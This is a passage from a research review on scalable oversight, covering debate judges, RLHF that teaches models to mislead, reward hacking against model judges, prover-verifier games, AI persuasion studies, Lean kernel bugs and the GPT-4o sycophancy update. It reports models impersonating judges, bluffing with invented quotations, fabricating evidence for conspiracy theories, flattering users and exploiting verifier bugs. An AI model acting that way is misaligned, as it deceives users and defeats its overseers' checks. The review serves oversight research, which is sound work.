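If weak judges can't decide between two sophisticated arguments, the arguers could try to resolve their disagreement themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions to which two models had given different answers, one of them right. In the debate version, the models defended their answers for five rounds. In the other version, they looked for exactly where they disagreed and could adopt each other's answer. Two much weaker models served as judges.

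Judges were right 62.1% of the time after these discussions. After debates, they were right 49.2% of the time, about what they would get by guessing between the two answers. When they read five rounds of argument from each model, with no exchange between the models, they were right 57.0% of the time.

These results reflect the arguers more than the judging. The models ended in agreement at least 96% of the time, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it accepts a false answer practically every time both models settle on one. Always believing the better of the two models would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the judges were after the discussion. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often converged on the wrong answer. Claude was initially right on 64% of those questions, but the judges' final answers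 were right on only about 38%.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason in good faith, and they warn of "agreement traps". Letting the models confer can be a sensible way to combine two experts if that assumption holds, but otherwise it gives up the feature of debate that protects a weak verifier, an opponent with a reason to expose a lie. Discussion also loses its advantage over debate when the judges are better. For GPT-4o and Claude, it scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judges and about 3 points lower with stronger ones.

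### Model judges in place of people

The experiments on critics, ability gaps and disagreement used only model judges, which are cheap. Whether the results apply to human judges depends on whether the two kinds of judge make similar mistakes.

Average accuracy can make human and model judges look alike. In the debates about COVID-19, Rahman and colleagues found that people were right 70.1% of the time and a model judge 69.8%. When they gave models the backgrounds and beliefs of particular participants, accuracy rose to 78.5%. But a model that imitates a person's errors ought to be wrong about as often as that person. A more accurate model may be useful as an overseer, but it isn't a good stand-in for someone who can be misled.

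Carro and colleagues found larger differences. Before debate, people were right on about half of the specific questions and unprompted models on about 80%, presumably because the facts were in the models' training data. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance, and the accuracy of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

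The researchers also instructed models to hold the wrong general belief, so that the models would start from the same position as the misinformed humans. Their reactions varied widely.

| Judges with the wrong general belief | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 6% |

Debate corrected many false beliefs among people, but an experiment with only Claude or GPT-5.2 as the judge would have suggested that it entrenches them. The models may have been following their instructions more than weighing the evidence. They were instructed to answer from the assigned point of view and also to revise it if the arguments were good enough, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model might interpret these instructions as conflicting.

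Small changes in wording can also affect a judge's score. When Elasky and colleagues removed the sceptical instructions, the Qwen judge's score on solutions without commentary rose by 8.5 points, while the gpt-oss judge's fell by 7. Neither score is therefore a fixed property of the model that one could compare with a person's reliability.

Carro and colleagues also had panels of models discuss the debates. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with different assigned beliefs, a lone member with the right answer gave it up during discussion 26% of the time, while a lone member with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, lone members gave up a right answer 19% of the time and corrected a wrong one 26% of the time. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference to accuracy in either kind of panel.

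Testing a model is the right approach for schemes in which that model will be the judge. But these tests don't provide the lower bound on human reliability that Zhang and colleagues' theorem requires. Even a model that matched people's average accuracy could be misled by different arguments.

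## Experiments with arguers optimised to convince

Soundness must hold against every possible prover, and no experiment can try them all. Researchers can approximate the worst case by optimising the arguer against the judge. They can train it on the judge's verdicts, select its most convincing messages, or tell it to win. Such tests can only put a lower bound on the soundness error. If an optimised liar fools the judge 40% of the time, the error is at least 40%. A liar's failure doesn't show that the judge is sound, because a better liar might still succeed.

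### Nine lies for every image

In the 2018 digit experiment, the debates were small enough for a computer to search for the best play. Before each move, a player simulated 10,000 ways the game might continue and saw how the judge, a fixed neural network, would rule at the end of each. Irving and colleagues tried all nine wrong labels for every image and counted the image as a loss for the honest player if any of them won. This let the liar choose both the false claim and the argument for it, so the result is close to a worst-case figure. On about 11% of the images, a lie beat an honest player using the same amount of search.

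Irving and colleagues think these lies probably clustered on the digits 8 and 9 because the rules allowed players to reveal only the white pixels that make up the digit. A 5, for example, is easy to pass off as an 8, because an 8 covers most of the 5's strokes and the liar can reveal pixels that fit both. A black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke would refute the lie, but the honest player isn't allowed to reveal one.

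This weakness came from the judge and the rules together, so testing the judge longer on random pixels would not have revealed it. The clustering also suggests changing the rules to let players reveal black pixels.

Whether the liar had to name a label in advance mattered even more. In one version of the game, it didn't have to, and it won if the judge chose any wrong label.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest player wins, liar uncommitted | Honest player wins, liar committed |
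|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge did better with four pixels against a committed liar than with six against an uncommitted one. Commitment protects the judge for the same reason that a prover has to fix a Sudoku grid before the verifier picks a row.

### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the developers train the first model to score highly on the predicted ratings. An answer that only looks right can score as well as one that is right, so training can reward misleading answers even though nobody tells the model to deceive anyone.

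In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training models to convince affects human judges. They trained small open models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the reading questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on users' preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming tasks, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that student judges mostly wrote a few simple tests. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

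Training raised people's approval rate for the model's answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed the share that were correct. The next table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Its last two columns are calculated assuming that evaluators err independently and that all the wrong answers are equally convincing.

| Task | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | Majority of eleven approves, before | Majority of eleven approves, after |
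|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% | 27% | 85% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 41% | 92% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 7% | 44% |

Voting would have helped with all three tasks before training. After training, it would have made results worse on the reading questions and barely helped with the programs.

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so they weren't being lazy. But the trained model invented more believable evidence and argued consistently for one answer, while the untrained model sometimes contradicted itself. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, so the students evaluating them relied more on their own tests, which those programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program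 passed all of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, while the untrained model's program failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, the resulting model's wrong answers misled people far less often. The damage came from the flawed reward. According to Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, the reward model for the reading questions was never given the passage, so it could only score how an argument sounded. The model in training was given only the opening, which was not enough to answer 86% to 88% of the questions, so it had no way to learn the right answers. In their rerun, it gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

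Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole passage and switched to a newer model that could read it. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not test people. Wen's team told them that the limited information was intentional, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

Experiments on people show that arguments optimised to sound right can fool most readers, even those who have the source in front of them. These experiments are poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces such arguments, because training is less likely to teach a model to mislead when the model can win approval by being right.

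### How model judges fail

Language models now do much of the rating in place of people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. They used the correct answers only for measurement.

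The model's accuracy rose at first and then fell while its reward kept climbing, a pattern called *reward hacking*. The model had learned to write comments in its solutions as if it were the judge. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems faulty. It impersonated the judge roughly 90% of the time by about 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. Meanwhile the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

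The reward for each solution was the average of eight separate verdicts, a form of amplification by repetition. This didn't help, because the model had found something that worked repeatedly on the same judge. Two other changes also failed. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, reward hacking came sooner, and when the model had to number its steps, accuracy peaked lower and then dropped quickly.

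A model can persuade a judge without further training if someone samples many of its answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes an answer that scored higher than 99.8% of the others because it was long and set out in careful steps, although it was wrong and ignored the required format. Larger samples contain more of these elaborate answers. The paper proposes adding a second score that penalises answers unlike the good ones in the training data. This caught the wrong answer, probably because of its format, but it might miss one that looked ordinary.

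*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same kind of collapse, in which a model learned to get its evaluator to accept wrong solutions. The collapse didn't happen when the evaluator had the correct answers to 10% of the problems, or even 1%. If the model can't distinguish those problems from the rest, they work like random spot checks. The method needs someone who knows the answers to only a few of the problems.

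### Retraining the verifier

A judge that never changes gives the arguer a fixed target. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues let the verifier learn from the incorrect solutions that had fooled it. They used school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model played two provers, a "helpful" one rewarded for correct and convincing solutions and a "sneaky" one rewarded for incorrect and convincing solutions. In each round, a much smaller verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from all the earlier rounds, and the provers then trained against the new verifier.

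Kirchner and colleagues define soundness as a condition on every prover $\pi'$ in a model family $\mathcal{H}$ and every problem $x$:

$$\pi'(x)\text{ is wrong} \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0,$$

where $v$ is the verifier's score. The family contains models of the same kind as the helpful prover, so the definition asks for less than soundness against all provers. They prove that a verifier with this property and the matching form of completeness exists exactly when the game has a certain equilibrium, in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the provers make their best replies. The proof assumes that the provers can be any deterministic functions. It doesn't guarantee that training will find the equilibrium, so the experiments measured how much training a new liar needed before it succeeded.

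Retraining made the verifier harder to fool. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used to train it, no new attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the first round. When it was a thousandth of the prover's size, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4. A verifier as large as the prover didn't improve from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself. When the verifier was only a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable.

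None of these figures bounds the soundness error. Every round of the main experiment ended when the liar's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Retraining increased the computation needed for an attack, but a prover with more computing power could still carry one out.

Kirchner and colleagues also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and people checked them more slowly and less accurately. Training against the verifier avoided this. Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, until they did as well as they did with the untrained model's solutions, which resembled those written by people.

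The sneaky prover also improved with training. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes and its later ones a single subtle slip, and people caught fewer of these false solutions as the rounds went on. This result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If it holds, retraining has the awkward side effect of making false solutions harder for people to detect, because only the verifier is trained on each new round of them.

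The helpful prover, trained to be easy to check, also solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. This loss is known as the *legibility tax*. To avoid it, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between a solver, which looks for the right answer, and a translator, which rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check. The paper proves that the equilibria of this game are exactly the translators that are both faithful to the solver and checkable. In its experiments, training was stable and the tax disappeared.

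### Adding an opponent during training

Elasky and colleagues tested critics only on finished solutions and did not study whether critics help in training. Kenton and colleagues jointly trained one model as both solver and critic. If the solver's reward was $r$, the critic's was $1-r$.

With the critic, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed roughly steady through most of training. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that stays accurate if they keep training.

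But the critic was also an optimised arguer. In early trials its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge was impressed by length. A judge in that state rejects correct solutions along with wrong ones, so the failure was now one of completeness rather than soundness. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by capping critiques at 50 to 150 words, depending on the experiment, although some flaws take more than 150 words to explain. They expect optimised debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

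Instructions did not replace such a rule. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws. They often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, just like critics told to attack. When the solver was told to give wrong answers, it did so at first but gradually switched to solving the problems, because that was the easier way to win.

Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, which had to answer in under fifty words without reasoning first. The critic bluffed by making up quotations, accusing the solver of misreading the question and using bold type and capitals, and this judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply raised the judge's accuracy almost to that of the standard judge, although the replies were often tirades too. Judgement still declined at about the same rate as with the standard judge and a single critique.

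In a further experiment, the researchers gave a critic the answer key during training and rewarded it whenever the judge reached the true verdict. The critic learned fairly quickly to sort right solutions from wrong ones, but only slowly to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. An honest opponent that recognises every lie may therefore still lose some debates to a liar.

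The critic has to improve as the solver does. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, using a fixed critic gave no better results than using none. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the results differ partly because of the tasks, since Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training.

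### How far people can be moved

People are harder to experiment on than model judges, and nobody has trained an arguer against one human judge for thousands of rounds. The closest evidence comes from studies of persuasion. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models. Most of these issues have no agreed right answer, so the study measured how far opinions moved and, separately, how many of the models' 466,769 factual claims were accurate.

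In one method, a reward model trained on earlier conversations predicted how much each of at least twelve possible replies would change the person's mind, and the system sent the reply with the highest prediction. With open models, this raised the average shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. With the developers' own finished models, persuasion rose by only about 0.6 points. Choosing among independent attempts would have raised it much more, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the finished models' replies were too similar to offer much choice.

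Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the average shift from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than any other strategy tested, including storytelling and moral appeals. But the same instruction cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% in a version of GPT-4o from March 2025. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

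The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told an open model to make up information, it made more false claims but became no more convincing. Models that made more claims tended to be more persuasive, and they also got more wrong. Even so, selecting a model for persuasiveness is likely to produce a less accurate one.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used questions with definite answers. People took a ten-question quiz for money while a partner in a chat window argued for one of two answers. The partner was either another person, who earned money for succeeding, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a random draw decided whether the partner should argue for the right or the wrong answer.

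| Partner | Followed towards the right answer | Followed towards the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% |

People taking the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time, so many would have chosen the wrong answer without any encouragement. Arguing for the truth still had a large advantage. But Claude beat the human persuaders by only 3.5 points when arguing for right answers and by 10.3 when arguing for wrong ones, perhaps partly because there was less room for improvement on the right answers. A more persuasive partner's recommendation was therefore a less reliable guide to the truth for the quiz taker. Judging by the chat records, Claude's advantage seems to have come partly from expressing extreme confidence, with words such as "completely" and "totally".

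The advantage of truth disappeared when people discussed conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first three experiments, fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. A model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after.

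| Model | Average rise when it argued for the theory | Average fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

On average, people moved about as far towards a falsehood as away from one. In the first experiment, they also rated the arguments for the theories somewhat stronger than those against. But large shifts were more common towards the truth. Sixteen per cent of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

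The results for the quiz and the conspiracy theories may differ because of what people could check. A quiz taker can sometimes remember the answer or look again at an optical illusion, but few people can check a claim about a secret government programme in the middle of a conversation.

### Rules, warnings and corrections

Costello and colleagues also told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief in the theories by just 4.6 points, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. Some of the drop came from conversations in which the model declined to argue for the theory or ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect, largely by choosing and arranging true statements to suggest a false conclusion, as Kovařík and Carey's debaters do in theory.

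Such an instruction protects people only if the model follows it. In the last experiment, the researchers allowed four models to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The other three complied in at least 88% of conversations, and between 41% and 89% of their claims supporting the theories were false.

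Rules that the overseer can enforce depend less on the arguer's cooperation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Limiting an arguer to one short message would therefore reduce its influence, though an honest arguer would lose influence too.

Corrections had a strong effect. After the conversations in favour of a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. This result probably overstates what an opponent could do in a debate, because the researchers vouched for the correction and the model that had misled participants had no chance to reply.

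Carro and colleagues ran a harder test, since their judges had no such help. They instructed both debaters to use persuasive rhetoric, treat winning as their main objective and never concede. People still became more accurate after reading the debates, though many continued to choose the wrong answer.

Warnings are less well tested. Everyone in Liu and colleagues' quiz knew that their partner might be unhelpful, and Claude still led them to the wrong answer 46% of the time. The study had no unwarned group, so it can't show how much worse people would have done without a warning.

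Quiz takers became more cautious with experience. Claude's success with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while its success with right answers showed no significant decline. People who stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one had followed its advice 72.6% of the time before that, and followed it 60.5% of the time afterwards. They could learn to be cautious because Claude argued for wrong answers about half the time, often on questions they could answer themselves. They would have no such chance to learn if an arguer told the truth until the one question that mattered.

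## The record of real verification: refereed proofs, proof assistants and user feedback

Mathematicians sometimes accept bad proofs when they check one another's work, even though they have years of training and usually no deadline.

### Proofs that experts accepted

In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians accepted his proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it.

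Kempe's argument sets aside a country with at most five neighbours (every map has one), colours the rest of the map, and then puts the country back. If its neighbours already use all four colours, a neighbour has to change colour. Kempe would start from, for example, a red neighbour, follow every chain of touching red and green countries leading from it, and swap the two colours throughout, which keeps the colouring valid. A country with five neighbours can require two such swaps, and Kempe made both at once. Each swap works by itself, so a referee who checked them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. But together they can give two touching countries the same colour, as happens on a map of 25 countries that Heawood drew.

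The theorem is true, as Appel and Haken proved in 1976 with the help of a computer. Soundness fails only when a verifier accepts a false claim, so strictly speaking it didn't fail here. Kempe's readers accepted an invalid certificate for a true claim, which the Sudoku verifier would never do. We can't estimate from this case how often that happens, because nobody can count the undiscovered mistakes still in print.

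Referees can also fail to reach a verdict. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space. The proof was about 300 pages long and relied on large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years, they were 99% certain that it was correct but could not certify all of it, and the editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

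That 99% is the referees' confidence in one proof, not a soundness error of 1%. Completeness failed, because the verifiers ran out of effort before they could finish checking an honest proof of a true claim. Hales and his collaborators then rewrote the proof so that a computer could check every step, and finished in 2014. This took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, according to Hales (2026), *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

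### The same papers, two committees

Stories about single proofs can't show how much a verdict depends on who happens to give it. For that, two panels have to judge the same work, as they did in the experiments at the NeurIPS conference. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) gives the decisions from 2014:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
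| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers. If they had picked the same numbers of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 64 and both accepted about 11. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.33, only slightly higher than the 0.28 for the scientists who rated criticisms of *Nature* papers.

By 2021 submissions had grown more than fivefold. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) describes a repeat of the test to find out whether decisions had become less consistent. They had not, since the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with 26% in 2014 (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023).

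NeurIPS also examined the 203 papers that only one committee had accepted, and received feedback on 99 of them. In 48% of the multiple-choice responses, the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In other cases, the committees disagreed about the value of the work or how serious its limitations were.

A second committee would often reverse the first, so much of the variation behaves like random error. Averaging more committees would therefore make the decisions more consistent, though not necessarily more correct, because a borderline paper may have no right answer. The experiments also can't detect mistakes that both committees missed.

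### How a kernel checks a proof

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. A person or an AI system writes the proof, Lean expands it into elementary steps, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each step against a fixed set of rules.

Suppose one step combines a proof of "if $n$ is even, then $n^2$ is even" with a proof of "$n$ is even". The kernel compares the condition in the first with the statement the second proves. If they match, it accepts the combination as a proof of "$n^2$ is even". If the second proof is about another number $m$, the kernel rejects the step. Kempe's double swap would fail this check, because the next step needs a proof that the colouring is still valid after both swaps, and no such proof exists.

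Persuasive style has no effect on Lean's kernel. Lean discards comments before the kernel checks a proof, so an AI system gains nothing by describing a faulty step as routine. The kernel also checks the entire proof, so its result doesn't depend on random choices as it would in an interactive proof. If the rules are consistent and the kernel has no bugs, its soundness error is zero.

### The Riemann hypothesis

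On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. The communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

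The communities first had to be sure that the formal statement was right. It says that for every complex number $s$,

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\ne -2,-4,-6,\ldots,\quad s\ne 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are distributed. The hypothesis has always excluded the zeros at $-2$, $-4$ and so on. The condition $s \ne 1$ is needed because $\zeta$ is undefined at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

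Specialists had vetted this statement, and it was in Mathlib well before the proof appeared, so the prover couldn't adjust the claim to suit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the statement together with a formal proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. Deriving a known theorem from the same definitions is some evidence that the definitions are right.

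Next, dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and all got the same exported proof. Someone wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly that statement. Several checkers, including the official kernel, then examined the exported proof, which contains no code that could run and interfere with them.

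According to the log in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, all 175,187 modules compiled without errors. The checker nanoda took just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and a newer checker, con-leche, accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads.

Sutherland also checked which axioms the proof uses and found only Lean's three standard ones. This check matters because anyone can add an axiom to a Lean file. Someone who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could then prove it in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof.

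People had to judge only one short statement and the definitions behind it, not the 17 million lines. Those definitions already existed, which isn't true of every theorem.

### When the formal statement says something else

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, gives a small example. Someone might state Fermat's Last Theorem as $a^n+b^n\ne c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n\ge 3$. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so this statement is false.

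People would notice that slip, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no such $n$ would exist, so the statement would be true and a trivial proof would pass every check.

Such slips are easy to spot in two lines but not in several thousand. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. To understand the statement, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Xena reports not yet having come across anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases, and describes the existence of the proof as the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A proof rules out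 errors that make the statement false, but not errors that make it too weak.

Sometimes a paper's Lean code proves a different theorem from the paper's main one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the conjecture. Formal checking would have been useful for the rest of the release, since OpenAI has retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

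Even when the formal theorem is the right one, the written explanation may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that

$$p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1\ge 0\quad\text{for } x\ge -1$$

and asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof factorises $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is negative at $x=0$, although $p(0)=1$. The model found the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and produced a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the original argument was sound.

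Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and uses a different calculation. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's reasoning, not that the paper is wrong. Similarly, because the four-colour theorem now has a formal proof, an AI system could attach valid Lean code to Kempe's article without repairing the article's argument.

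They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. No program can therefore take over the comparison for every text, though specialists can still agree on a short statement like the Riemann hypothesis.

### Bugs in the kernel

According to the Collatz conjecture, you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted, but it exploited a bug, and the conjecture is still open.

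*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel built an auxiliary definition when it processed certain complicated data types. This definition omitted some parts of the original, so the kernel never checked them. An invalid expression in one of those parts could make the kernel accept a proof of "False", from which every other statement follows.

Lean's developers recommend running a second, independently written checker. Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of one such checker, nanoda. That version examined the expression the kernel had skipped but wrongly accepted it because of a different bug, already fixed in the latest release. Two checkers with unrelated flaws are much safer than one if bad proofs arise by accident, but a prover who knows both flaws can write a single proof that exploits both.

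The bug is like a Sudoku checker's failure to check the boxes. Proofs written in the normal way couldn't trigger it, because another part of Lean catches the invalid expression first. An attacker had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. A test on ordinary proofs would therefore have given the kernel a perfect score, even though its soundness error was 100%.

That same summer, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) recorded a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug didn't let attackers do anything new, because exploiting it required a kind of access that already let them cheat in cruder ways.

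Paulson (2026), a computer scientist known for the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later de Moura reported that an AI system specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, so Paulson may still be right about the historical record, but they are good evidence that a second checker is worth running.

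It is less clear whether AI systems will cheat this way unprompted. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions. Training AI systems on the kernel's verdicts, however, would give them an incentive to find such bugs.

Breitner's response was con-leche, which the AI model Claude wrote under his supervision. It comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided the set theory behind the proof is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) lists what people still have to trust, including the compiler and the other software that con-leche runs on. A second version written in Rust, con-ron, guards against faults in that software, because the two languages are unlikely to share a fault.

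Lean's developers had a fix for the Collatz bug within an hour of the report, and anyone can recheck old proofs with the corrected kernel. Nobody can correct a human referee this way or rerun all of the referee's past reviews.

### Approval from ChatGPT users

No proof assistant's kernel can check whether a chatbot is being kind or just flattering, so developers rely on people's reactions. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and four days later it started withdrawing it. The updated version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

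OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to the mixture of reward signals used in training. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

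| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Test for flattery | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI had to choose between the users' approval and the experts' unease, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

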